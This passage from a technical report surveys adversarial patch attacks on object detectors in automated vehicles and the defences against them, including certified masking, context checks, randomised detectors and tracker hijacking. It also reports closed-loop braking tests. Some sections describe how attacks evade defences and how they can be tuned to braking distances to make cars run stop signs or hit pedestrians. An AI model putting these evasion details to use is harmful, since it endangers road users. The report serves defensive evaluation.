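Researchers usually test a defence with the attacks they can think of, and a better attack may defeat it later. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind. To certify one annotated object, Xiang and colleagues choose the size and shape of the patch. For every permitted position, they look for a masked image in which the mask covers the entire patch and the detector still draws a good enough box on the object. If they find one every time, no pattern on such a patch can hide the object. This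 holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence, because the masked image contains none of the attacker's pixels.

He can still interfere in step 4, because the patch influences the base boxes. The proof therefore requires

( τ · |m| − |m outside b| ) / |b| > T

Here b is the object's true box, m is the box from the masked image, vertical bars mean area, and τ is the 60% limit from step 4. T is the share of the object that the final box must cover.

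Suppose the sign's box has an area of 1,000 pixels, and the box from the masked image has 800, of which 50 lie outside the sign. The attacker can get this box deleted only by creating another "stop sign" box that covers more than 480 of its pixels. At most 50 of those lie outside the sign, so the new box must cover more than 430 pixels of the sign. Whether or not the original box is deleted, the output contains a "stop sign" box over at least 43% of the sign.

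In the main tests T is 0, so any overlap is enough, as in the PASR measure. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a box around the whole image would also meet this standard. They built a second version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

Xiang and Mittal published DetectorGuard, the forerunner of ObjectSeeker, in 2021. It uses a certifiably robust image classifier to look for signs of objects and raises an alarm if the detector's boxes do not account for them. It does not restore the missing box and cannot guarantee the object's class. It gave false alarms on 5.2% of ordinary VOC images, 2.4% of COCO images and 0.2% of KITTI images.

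The table gives certified recall, the share of all annotated objects that each defence provably protects, for YOLOR against one square patch covering 1% of the image. By the earlier calculation, such a patch would be about 1.2 metres wide at a distance of ten metres. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width from the object, an "over" patch overlaps the object's box, and a "close" patch is any other. The figures ignore class labels to match DetectorGuard. Guaranteeing the class as well lowers ObjectSeeker's certified recall by at most 3.5 points.

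| Dataset and defence | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| KITTI, DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI, ObjectSeeker | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |

The detector's thresholds were set so that, without an attack, it finds 80% of objects on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. ObjectSeeker's certified recall can exceed 80% on KITTI because the certificate accepts any overlap with an object, while ordinary recall requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

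On road images, ObjectSeeker provably protects nearly every object the detector can find against a single patch far from the object. This is the strongest result against an indirect attack for any defence in this report. The protection is much weaker against a board right beside the target, and weaker still against a sticker on it. Objects that fail certification may still be safe, because failing means only that the proof does not rule out an attack.

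Larger patches make little difference unless they cover the target. On VOC, certified recall for close and far patches barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. Long, thin patches gave almost the same results as square ones. The detector's performance on half an image probably limits the far-patch result. The program keeps a box from a masked image only if its confidence is high, at least 0.8 on VOC. Lowering this threshold certifies more objects but adds false boxes.

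The certificate applies only to a single patch. Xiang and colleagues also tried two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, and combined the masks in pairs to remove both. On 200 VOC images, certified recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close patches and 5.1% for patches over the target. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates rather than guarantees. The SABER tests used up to 15 patterned objects in a scene, far more than the two patches tried here.

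Certification also requires each object's true box, which is available for a test set but not on the road. ObjectSeeker can still run in a car, but it cannot determine which of the signs ahead it provably protects. It also offers no guarantee against false objects. Many masked images still contain the patch, and if the patch produces a false box in one of them, step 5 may pass that box on. This could help an attacker who wants the car to brake unnecessarily.

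ObjectSeeker is also slow, because it runs the detector 121 times per image. DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as the detector alone, and it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when computing time is limited to less than 20 times the detector's run time. Xiang and colleagues reduced ObjectSeeker's time to 40 milliseconds per image by using ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics processors. Shrinking the images lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 40 milliseconds per image, ObjectSeeker is fast enough for one camera, but many automated vehicles have six or more.

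### A background with no clean half

ObjectSeeker depends on finding a half of the image that contains the target and none of the adversarial pattern, which an attacker can prevent by surrounding the target with the pattern. In *Adversarial Background*, a 2025 conference poster, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues applied an adversarial texture to the full scene. In simulation on VOC, the texture lowered YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 points without ObjectSeeker and by 35 points with it. In a physical experiment with a 70-inch monitor, the texture prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

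According to the poster, the attack defeats ObjectSeeker. This is a fair description of the defence's usefulness in these scenes, where it prevented less than a fifth of the damage, but the attack does not contradict the proof behind ObjectSeeker's certificate. If the texture extends to both sides of a person and also above and below, every masked image that shows the person also shows some of the texture. The certification procedure then finds no mask that removes the whole texture, so it does not certify the person. The proof gives no guarantee in this case, and the attack lies outside its assumptions.

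An attacker may not need a large texture to evade ObjectSeeker's masks. Huang, Kong and Lam's 2019 border left every pixel of the target unchanged, but it surrounded the target, so masking the half of the image that contains the whole border also hides the target. Xiang and colleagues describe their masks as suitable for patches of any shape, which is true of compact patches but not of a ring around the target. The board below the stop sign is easier to handle because a horizontal line can separate it from the sign.

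A street version of the full-scene attack would be difficult to build. The monitor was about 1.5 metres wide, but a texture would have to be about 11.5 metres wide to fill the width of a camera image from ten metres away. A smaller texture could surround a single pedestrian, but only while the pedestrian is between it and the car. A patterned wall behind a crossing is the most plausible case.

### Checking objects against the scene

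Some defences use spatial context to detect attacks. If an attacker makes a detector label a stop sign at a junction as a speed limit sign, that label may fit badly with the rest of the image. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) studied how well such checks resist an attacker who knows about them.

They tested SCEME, the checker proposed in *Connecting the Dots*. It extends Faster R-CNN with a network that links all the regions in an image and computes a context profile for each, a list of numbers describing how the region relates to other objects, the background and the scene. SCEME also has an autoencoder for each class, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct that class's profiles. The autoencoder reconstructs a profile poorly if it is unlike those in the training data, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

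SCEME detected most attacks that were not designed to evade it. Yin and colleagues then optimised their changes to mislead the object detector while keeping the profiles that SCEME checks normal. On VOC, the share of successful relabelling attacks that escaped SCEME rose from 19.92% to 90.51%. The alarm threshold was set to let 90% of ordinary images pass, so SCEME could no longer distinguish these attacked images from ordinary ones. Evading SCEME did make the attacks somewhat less successful against the detector, which output the false label in 88.63% of cases, compared with 97.02% for attacks not designed to evade SCEME. Scenes with many objects were harder to attack, probably because more relationships have to look right at once.

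The attacker did not need access to the exact system. Yin and colleagues also optimised hiding attacks on their own copy of it, trained on different photographs. These attacks hid 85.33% of the targets, and 86.57% of the successful attacks escaped the check.

ADC used faint changes to the whole image, or to the target alone. A pattern confined to a bench gives the attacker fewer pixels to mislead both the detector and the checker, so ADC's success rates do not apply to roadside patterns. They do show that testing a checker against attacks not designed to fool it is a poor way to judge its security.

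Hiding attacks pose a more basic problem for context checks because, as Yin and colleagues note, hiding an object generally does not violate the context. A street without a stop sign is still an ordinary street. SCEME nevertheless caught about 70% of the simple hiding attacks on VOC and 89% on COCO, probably because it examines the features of every proposed region, which the attack disturbs, and not just the final list of objects. An attacker can learn to avoid these disturbances.

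This approach also conflicts with defences such as Grad-defense, which limit the influence of the surroundings. A context check needs information to travel between regions, but an indirect pattern reaches its target by the same kind of path. Limiting context is the better choice against an indirect hiding attack, because it weakens the pattern's influence whether or not the result looks plausible. However, it lowers accuracy, perhaps especially for partly covered objects.

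The two approaches could be combined in separate networks. A detector with little access to context would report the objects, and a second network would look at the whole scene and raise alarms without being able to delete anything. A pattern on a bench might then cause a false alarm, but it could not hide the sign by fooling the second network. The first detector would still have to work well without much context, and the second network would still raise false alarms. At SCEME's tested threshold, it would raise one per second on average for a camera taking ten images a second.

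### Covering a located patch

If the car can locate the pattern in the image, it can paint over it. Bunzel and Gelbing (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion* by digitally covering patches with areas of different sizes and colours. They used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, and COCO images with a robust version of DPatch.

Researchers have found that covering an adversarial patch once it has been located can neutralise it. The alternative is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the area with an invented background. Covering takes less computation and avoids many of the false detections that occur when a diffusion model adds objects that were not in the scene.

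The method suits indirect attacks better than direct ones. A grey rectangle over a patterned bench hides none of the stop sign, but one over a sticker on the sign also hides part of the sign. If the program covers a harmless poster by mistake, little is lost unless the poster is next to something important.

Finding the patch is the difficult step. For an indirect attack, the program has to search the entire image, and ordinary streets contain many bright, detailed patterns. The attacker can also optimise the pattern to avoid detection, which worked against Saha and colleagues' patch recogniser.

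### New detectors for every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates new versions of the detector from random numbers for each camera frame, to try to deny attackers a fixed network on which to optimise a pattern. The system is trained only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on a particular kind of patch.

A network that produces all the weights of another network, called a HyperNetwork, would be far too large for this purpose. AdROD produces only small changes to the existing weights:

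Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ is the weight matrix of one layer, and B and A are two narrow matrices computed from the random numbers. For a 256 × 256 layer, Θ has 65,536 entries, while B and A together have 2,048 at the width of four that Wu and colleagues chose. For the small YOLO model they defended, using the narrow matrices reduced the generator from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

The same random numbers determine how AdROD scrambles the input. It divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, in a different order for each colour channel. Each generated detector learns to detect objects in images scrambled in its own way. In a test with patterned stop signs, changing the weights alone lowered the attack success rate from 70.5% to 61.3%, scrambling alone lowered it to 49.8%, and the two together lowered it to 19.5%.

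Neither step requires locating the pattern, which is a clear advantage against indirect attacks. Scrambling affects a pattern on a bench as much as one on the sign.

AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame. To limit false boxes, it keeps only the confident boxes and the ten weaker ones on which the detectors disagree most. Disagreement suggests a suppressed object, because an adversarial pattern rarely suppresses an object equally in all ten detectors. AdROD-I then adds the normal detector's results. AdROD-II usually runs only the normal detector and tracks the objects it finds. If an object abruptly vanishes for three frames, AdROD-II runs the generated detectors one after another until it finds the object again.

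AdROD-I takes 13.11 times as long as the unprotected detector and runs at 5.4 frames per second on the car computer that Wu and colleagues used. AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames per second when there is no attack and averages 13.9 under attack. In the same comparison, ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as the unprotected detector. Accuracy under normal conditions falls only slightly. On COCO, AdROD-I lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 56.2% to 54.1%.

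#### Patterns near a traffic light

Most of the AdROD tests put the pattern on the target, but Wu and colleagues give the traffic light as their example of a target with the pattern placed near it. They digitally added a pattern to 505 of their own photographs in two sizes, "flush" and "wide". The table gives the success rates, counting an attack as successful if the detector missed the light, gave it the wrong class or placed its box badly.

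| Defence | Flush pattern | Wide pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 72.9% |
| JPEG compression | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | 29.0% | 51.2% |
| Jedi | 26.1% | 54.7% |
| Training on patched stop signs | 23.4% | 48.3% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 16.7% | 35.1% |
| AdROD-I | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| SAC | 5.7% | 13.1% |

AdROD-I stopped more than 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in both cases, but SAC did better. SAC uses a trained network to find patches, completes their outlines and then removes them. Wu and colleagues explain that it mainly targets square patches with fine, noisy textures, such as the traffic-light pattern. On their four stop-sign patterns, attacks succeeded as often with SAC as without any defence, while AdROD-I lowered the success rates to between 15.3% and 21.8%. AdROD-I is therefore the more dependable defence against an attacker who can choose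 the pattern's texture and shape.

ObjectSeeker did poorly even though it should handle a pattern beside the target fairly well. Part of the reason is probably that ObjectSeeker guarantees only a box that overlaps the target, while Wu and colleagues count a badly fitting box as a successful attack. A pattern flush with the light may also leave too narrow a gap for a line to pass through.

The near-target test was digital, with no printed pattern and no plain board of the same size as a control.

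#### Printed patches and informed attackers

The physical tests used a direct attack, a printed patch on a stop sign. As a camera on a vehicle approached from 20 metres, the undefended detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. The attack's average success rate over the approach was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. The defences helped less in recordings that a third party made at 20 km/h with a different, wide-angle camera. In those recordings, the more detailed of two patches succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II.

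Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who know how AdROD works but cannot predict its random numbers. The best of these attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against AdROD-I, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without that knowledge. This small increase is encouraging, but the test may understate what an informed attacker can achieve. Patches optimised on ten generated detectors did worse than those optimised on two, and they hid the sign from the undefended detector in no more than a third of cases, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary patch. The optimisation seems to have produced weak patterns, and a better method or more computing time might find stronger ones. AdROD has no certificate that rules this out. The tests also covered only patterns on stop signs, so the traffic-light results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the defence.

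Another weakness of AdROD-II is that it reacts only when an object it has already tracked disappears. If a pattern hides the target from the moment it comes into view, the extra detectors never start. Wu and colleagues consider such continuous suppression difficult and suggest running the extra detectors at regular intervals as a fallback. The board below the stop sign would probably trigger the extra detectors without this fallback, since it worked mainly at close range, after the detector had already found the sign.

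Finally, they connected AdROD to a simulated car that had to stop at a patterned stop sign. The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. With either mode of AdROD, the car missed none at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car still missed none with AdROD-I, but it occasionally missed one with AdROD-II because the sign appeared in too few frames for the tracker to react in time.

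## From a missed detection to what the vehicle does

Most attack studies, direct or indirect, count a detector's errors in single images or video frames. Such an error is dangerous only if it has a system-level effect, meaning it changes what the vehicle does. Few studies test for this effect, but in Wu and colleagues' simulation, the undefended car ran patterned stop signs.

Several programs run between the detector and the brakes. A tracker links detections from successive frames into a path for each object. In a vehicle with several types of sensor, a fusion step combines the objects detected by the camera with those from LiDAR or radar. A planner predicts where the objects will go and chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these steps can correct a detector's error or pass it on.

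### How a tracker keeps an object alive

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for every object and updates them with each new frame:

1. A Kalman filter uses the stored position and velocity to predict where the object should be now.
2. The tracker matches the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, usually by their IoU.
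3. If an object has a match, the filter corrects its estimate, giving some weight to the prediction and some to the new detection.
4. If an object has no match, the tracker assumes that it has moved as predicted.

Two thresholds make the tracker tolerant of errors. It accepts a new object only after H detections in a row, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes an object only after R frames in a row without a match, which covers brief misses. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set R to two seconds of video and H to 0.2 seconds. At 30 frames a second, R is 60 and H is 6. With these settings, if a pattern hides a tracked stop sign for a second and a half, the tracker keeps the sign and the planner can still react to it.

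An attacker who can only hide a tracked object must hide it in 60 consecutive frames to erase it. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98%, because an attack that works in 59 of 60 frames (98.3%) still lets the tracker find the object once. They knew of no attack that came close to that rate. The attack they cite as the most robust at the time had a 72% success rate in a road test.

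If each frame is an independent trial, a detector that misses an object in 90% of frames has a 0.2% chance (0.9⁶⁰) of missing it 60 times in a row. At a miss rate of 98%, the chance is 30% (0.98⁶⁰). An attacker would need a miss rate of 98.9% for a 50% chance.

Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene from the same angle and in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. Long runs of misses are therefore more common than the calculation for independent frames gives. A pattern with an average miss rate of 60% might hide a sign in every frame of the first part of the approach, then fail in all the rest.

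The 98% figure also depends on the value of R, and Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems often use smaller values. They repeated their tests with R = 5 and H = 2. If misses are independent across frames and occur 90% of the time, the chance of five in a row is 59%.

More importantly, the figure applies only to an object that the tracker has already accepted. If a pattern works from the moment a sign comes into view, the attacker only has to keep the detector from reaching six detections in a row. A car travelling at 56 km/h covers 20 metres in about 38 frames. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance of six consecutive detections within that distance is about 24%. An attack that works at long range can therefore succeed with a much lower miss rate than one that starts when the car is close. The printed board below a stop sign, which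 worked mainly at close range, would need the higher miss rate.

### Moving a box instead of hiding it

Jia and colleagues also found an attack, which they call tracker hijacking, that avoids this requirement. For one or a few frames, the pattern removes the detector's box for a car and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The false box overlaps the tracker's predicted box enough that the tracker matches them and estimates that the car is moving sideways. By the time the pattern stops working, the tracked position has drifted away from the real car, and the detector's correct box may no longer match it. In that case, the tracker treats the real car as a new object and ignores it for H frames, while the false path continues for up to R frames.

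A false box in a single frame can distort the tracker's estimate of a car's speed because frames are so close together. If the tracker accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.3, the false box can be shifted sideways by 54% of the car's width, or about a metre. A metre in a thirtieth of a second is roughly 30 metres per second. The Kalman filter gives the new detection only part of the weight, so its estimate will be lower, but it can still be badly wrong.

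In a "move-out" attack, a car ahead appears to leave the lane, so the vehicle behind may not brake for it. In a "move-in" attack, a parked car appears to pull out, which can cause an emergency stop.

Jia and colleagues tested hijacking on 20 driving videos with YOLOv3. It took two to three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time when the attack lasted three frames. Attacks that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time when they lasted fewer than R frames.

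*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how much of this a patch can achieve. It reports that the 2019 evaluation set the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of making the detector produce them. In the paper's own tests, patches generated with the 2019 method succeeded 20.69% of the time digitally and never physically. The paper promotes a rival method, but it tests both under the same conditions.

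ControlLoc uses a 32-inch screen on the back of a car. The screen plays an ordinary advertisement in which one frame shifts the car's bounding box and three more hide the car. The attacker knows the detector's internals but only the tracker's matching rule. In digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and took 2.8 frames on average.

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues filmed the screen from an approaching vehicle and ran the videos through the detector and tracker of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They recorded five videos for each of the 72 combinations of four sideways positions, three kinds of lighting and six backgrounds. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's box for the real car no longer matched any tracked object when the attack ended. The attack succeeded in 79% of the videos. It worked better for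 move-in (87%) than for move-out (70.5%), and better under cloud (87%) than in sunshine (77%) or at night (73%).

Ma and colleagues then fed the measured shifts into Apollo in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each scenario. In the paper's results section, 72.1% of move-out attacks caused a collision and 82.9% of move-in attacks caused an unnecessary emergency stop. The abstract gives 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for emergency stops, so the emergency-stop rate is uncertain. Without an attack, there were no collisions or unnecessary emergency stops. Move-out attacks often failed at 10 km/h because the deception could expire before the car reached the vehicle in front.

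When Apollo's sensor fusion treated the camera as the main sensor, the attack still succeeded 76.8% of the time. When LiDAR was the main sensor, it often corrected the camera's error, but Ma and colleagues give no success rate for that case, so we don't know how much protection it provides.

In both hijacking studies, the pattern was on the tracked car, so their results apply to indirect attacks only by analogy. To hijack a tracker, a pattern on a bench would have to remove another object's box and create a false one at a precise distance from it, which is harder than just hiding the object. The objects in *SABER* could suppress the detection of a vehicle beside them or add false boxes, but hijacking requires both at once.

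Small position errors can affect braking even without a patch. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied an attacker who falsifies the sensor data that cars share with each other. In simulation, the attacker shifted the perceived position of a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane, making the lane seem clear. In 4 of 10 runs, the victim's car braked later than it should have, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. In the worst run, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

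### Stop signs in closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle reacts to its detections, and its reaction changes what the camera records next. Such a test has to consider the braking distance, which for speed v and deceleration a is

d = v² / 2a

Braking hard at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. An attack that hides a stop sign only within these distances achieves little, because the car should already be braking.

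*On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested two well-known direct attacks on stop signs in a closed loop. Neither had any system-level effect at speeds typical of roads with stop signs. This was a conference poster with early results, and the same group published a fuller study a year later.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size patterned signs and filmed them by a real road from 45 metres to 4 metres away. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs in each distance range. They then simulated a car driving towards a sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and randomly deleted detections at the measured miss rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver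 assistance system.

The five combinations of attack and detector succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, and the best succeeded in 71.2%, but the car still stopped at the sign in every run. The table shows why for the attack on YOLOv5, giving the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, including for a patch that the group later redesigned.

| Distance to the sign | No patch | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
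|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

The original patch worked well at distances over 30 metres, where the detector often missed the plain sign too. Between 20 and 25 metres, the last stretch before a car at 35 mph has to brake, the detector found the patterned sign in 88% of frames, and the tracker accepted it.

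The measurements also show that an average success rate can be misleading. The 71.2% average is for YOLOv2, which never detected even the plain sign from more than 20 metres away. Over the same distances, YOLOv2 missed the plain sign 66.4% of the time on average, so the patch added about five percentage points.

These attacks caused no violations because of how they were made, so the result does not show that the vehicle is safe. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which a missed detection can still prevent the car from braking in time. With the redesigned patch for YOLOv5, the car ran the sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph (after a further adjustment), 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

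Braking strength also matters. At 35 mph, the original YOLOv5 patch caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentler braking (3.4 m/s²) it caused them in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's thresholds. Some of these violations might have happened without a patch, because gentle braking from that speed takes 36 metres and YOLOv5 misses most plain signs at that distance. The comparison does not include a plain sign, so it cannot show how many.

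The reassuring result for the original stop-sign attacks did not hold for pedestrians. In the same simulator, the vehicle hit a pedestrian wearing an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and in 82% with the redesigned pattern. With YOLOv5 and the original pattern, there were no collisions at 25 mph, but the vehicle hit the pedestrian in 60% of runs at 35 mph. These tests also lacked a control, which here would be a pedestrian in an ordinary T-shirt.

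Deleting detections at random treats the frames within each distance range as independent. In reality, the misses would cluster more, which would help an attacker who needs many in a row. The simulation may therefore understate what a moderately successful patch can do.

### Signs that production cars remember

Cars on sale today may keep a detected sign in memory for much longer than a tracker would. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They made the patterns using public detection models, because manufacturers keep theirs secret, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

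Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, an attack could succeed every time against a few car functions.

Wang and colleagues think that part of the explanation is a feature they call spatial memorization. Once the car has detected a sign, it remembers the sign's type and location until it has passed it, however long that takes. To defeat this, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability pᵢ at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

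P(sign stays hidden) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With ten such moments and a success rate of 80% at each, a hiding attack succeeds 11% of the time, while an attack that creates a false sign almost always succeeds. When Wang and colleagues applied measures of this kind to earlier hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90%, some of those rates fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model's internals.

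This counts strongly against indirect attacks that take effect late, such as the board below the stop sign, because a car with spatial memory would remember a sign it had already detected. Spatial memory would protect pedestrians much less, because they move and their remembered positions soon become useless.

Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-authored both hijacking papers and all three stop-sign studies, so tests by unconnected groups would make the findings much more convincing.

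### When the camera moves around the target

A pattern that works from one viewpoint can lose its effect when the camera moves. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, built a simulation system to test this. They compared four adversarial textures on one car model, three from earlier papers and one of their own. They used the transformer detector DETR for the whole comparison and had optimised their own texture against it.

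They filmed the car from two fixed positions and along three paths: a flyover, a tight circle and a wide circle. The table gives DETR's average precision for the car in clear noon light, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Texture | Fixed, raised camera | Flyover | Tight circle | Wide circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
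| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

From the raised camera, the ALLUDE and RAUCA textures both hid the car completely in all nine weather and lighting conditions. No texture evaded detection across the moving-camera views. RAUCA came closest, and ALLUDE's texture did no better there than the random pattern.

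From the raised camera, DETR detected the car with the random pattern perfectly at noon, but DETR's average precision fell to 0.10 at dusk and to zero at night and in heavy fog. It still found the ordinary car every time in those conditions. A researcher who tested an optimised pattern only at night, and compared it only with ordinary paint, could credit the optimisation with an effect that almost any busy pattern would have.

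In a broader test, Phute and colleagues sampled combinations of object, weather, detector, optimisation method and camera path, and made a new texture for each. After they removed 14 cases in which the detector missed the object anyway, 40 of the remaining 86 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 78% with the fixed, raised camera and 20% in the flyover. The type of object mattered even more. Attacks succeeded against all 8 traffic lights but only 3 of 10 stop signs and 1 of 10 pedestrians.

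ALLUDE put its textures on the target itself, and its camera paths differ from those in traffic. A camera in a following car records mostly the rear of the car ahead, from a fairly steady angle, which is easier for an attacker than a full circle around the target. The angle changes more when a car passes a pattern beside the road, a case ALLUDE did not test.

### Two pedestrians and a false stop sign

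In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether patterned T-shirts could make a simulated car stop for a sign that was not there. They removed the stop sign from a junction and placed one or two pedestrians on the pavement. The pattern looked like a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape. The car used Simlingo, a driving program based on a language model. The researchers chose Simlingo because it was the only one of 27 available agents that obeyed stop signs properly.

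A single pedestrian with the whole pattern never stopped the car. In preliminary checks, the pattern worked on an ordinary signpost and on a pedestrian enlarged until the pattern was as big as a stop sign, so it was probably too small on a pedestrian of normal size. The researchers then split the pattern between two pedestrians, who stood so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. In some runs the pair walked along the pavement at about the speed of the slow-moving car. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped completely because of a perceived stop sign.

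| T-shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Patterned camellia | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The car stopped in five of the ten runs with people walking in a pair and in none of the ten other runs, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). Walking in a pair kept the image in view for longer, and the car slowed down before it reached the junction.

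The evidence that the optimised pattern matters is much weaker. With only ten runs each, five stops is not significantly different from three (p = 0.65) or from one (p = 0.14). When only one of the two walking pedestrians wore half an image, the plain flower did as well as the pattern, with three stops for the left half and two for the right. In the driving program's frame-by-frame reports, the plain flower produced a higher ratio of stop signs to pedestrians than the pattern (25.6 against 13.9). On YOLOv5, the model used to make the pattern, the pattern succeeded in 32.57% of images and the plain flower in 0.66%, but most of that advantage apparently did not carry over to the car's behaviour.

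The attack also creates an object instead of hiding one, so its results are weak evidence of how easily a pattern could make a car overlook a pedestrian. They do suggest that a pattern has to keep working for some time to influence a car, which is harder for a fixed object at the roadside.

### What a reliability test should measure

The most important measurements for an indirect attack concern the unaltered objects. A test should record separately whether the car detects each unaltered pedestrian, vehicle and sign near the pattern, and how far each is from the car's path. An average over the whole scene hides these details, and even Cao and colleagues' stricter measure counts an image as a success no matter where the hidden pedestrian is. None of the closed-loop tests described above altered one object and measured whether the car still reacted properly to an unaltered one beside it. Such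 an experiment would answer the central question about indirect attacks much more directly than more mAP values would.

Each scene also needs at least three versions: one without the added object, one with a plain or randomly patterned object of the same size in the same place, and one with the optimised pattern. *Off the Rails* (2026) shows how much the result of such a control depends on the measure used. It tested patches on four planners that generate a driving path from sensor data. In one recorded drive, a random texture had a "success rate" of 100% on one planner, although it changed no planner's collision rate. The optimised patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. The rates reported for that drive are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that they come from only a handful of cases.

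Studies should report the length and location of each gap in detection instead of frame-by-frame rates. *TPatch* (2024), which tested a patch that works only when the attacker triggers it, reports the highest success rate over any 150 consecutive frames. For hiding attacks, this was 100% in tests with a real vehicle. This measure is more informative than an average over all frames, but the attack worked only up to about 6 metres away. At that distance, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is already travelling below about 30 km/h. A useful report would therefore give the longest gap, the distance at which it starts, and whether the tracker is still tracking the object when the car has to brake.

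The test should then cover several speeds, braking strengths and tracker settings, because each of them changed the outcome in the stop-sign simulations. Wu and colleagues count marginal stops separately from missed ones, which shows when a car is close to failing. To imitate an overloaded computer, they also slowed the perception system while the controller kept running at 20 updates a second. For the undefended car, driving speed affected the results more than perception rate did. Time to collision, the measure used in the study of falsified shared data, suits moving traffic better, where there is no stop line.

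Finally, ten runs are too few to establish that an attack is harmless. If an attack never succeeds in ten independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs with no successes.
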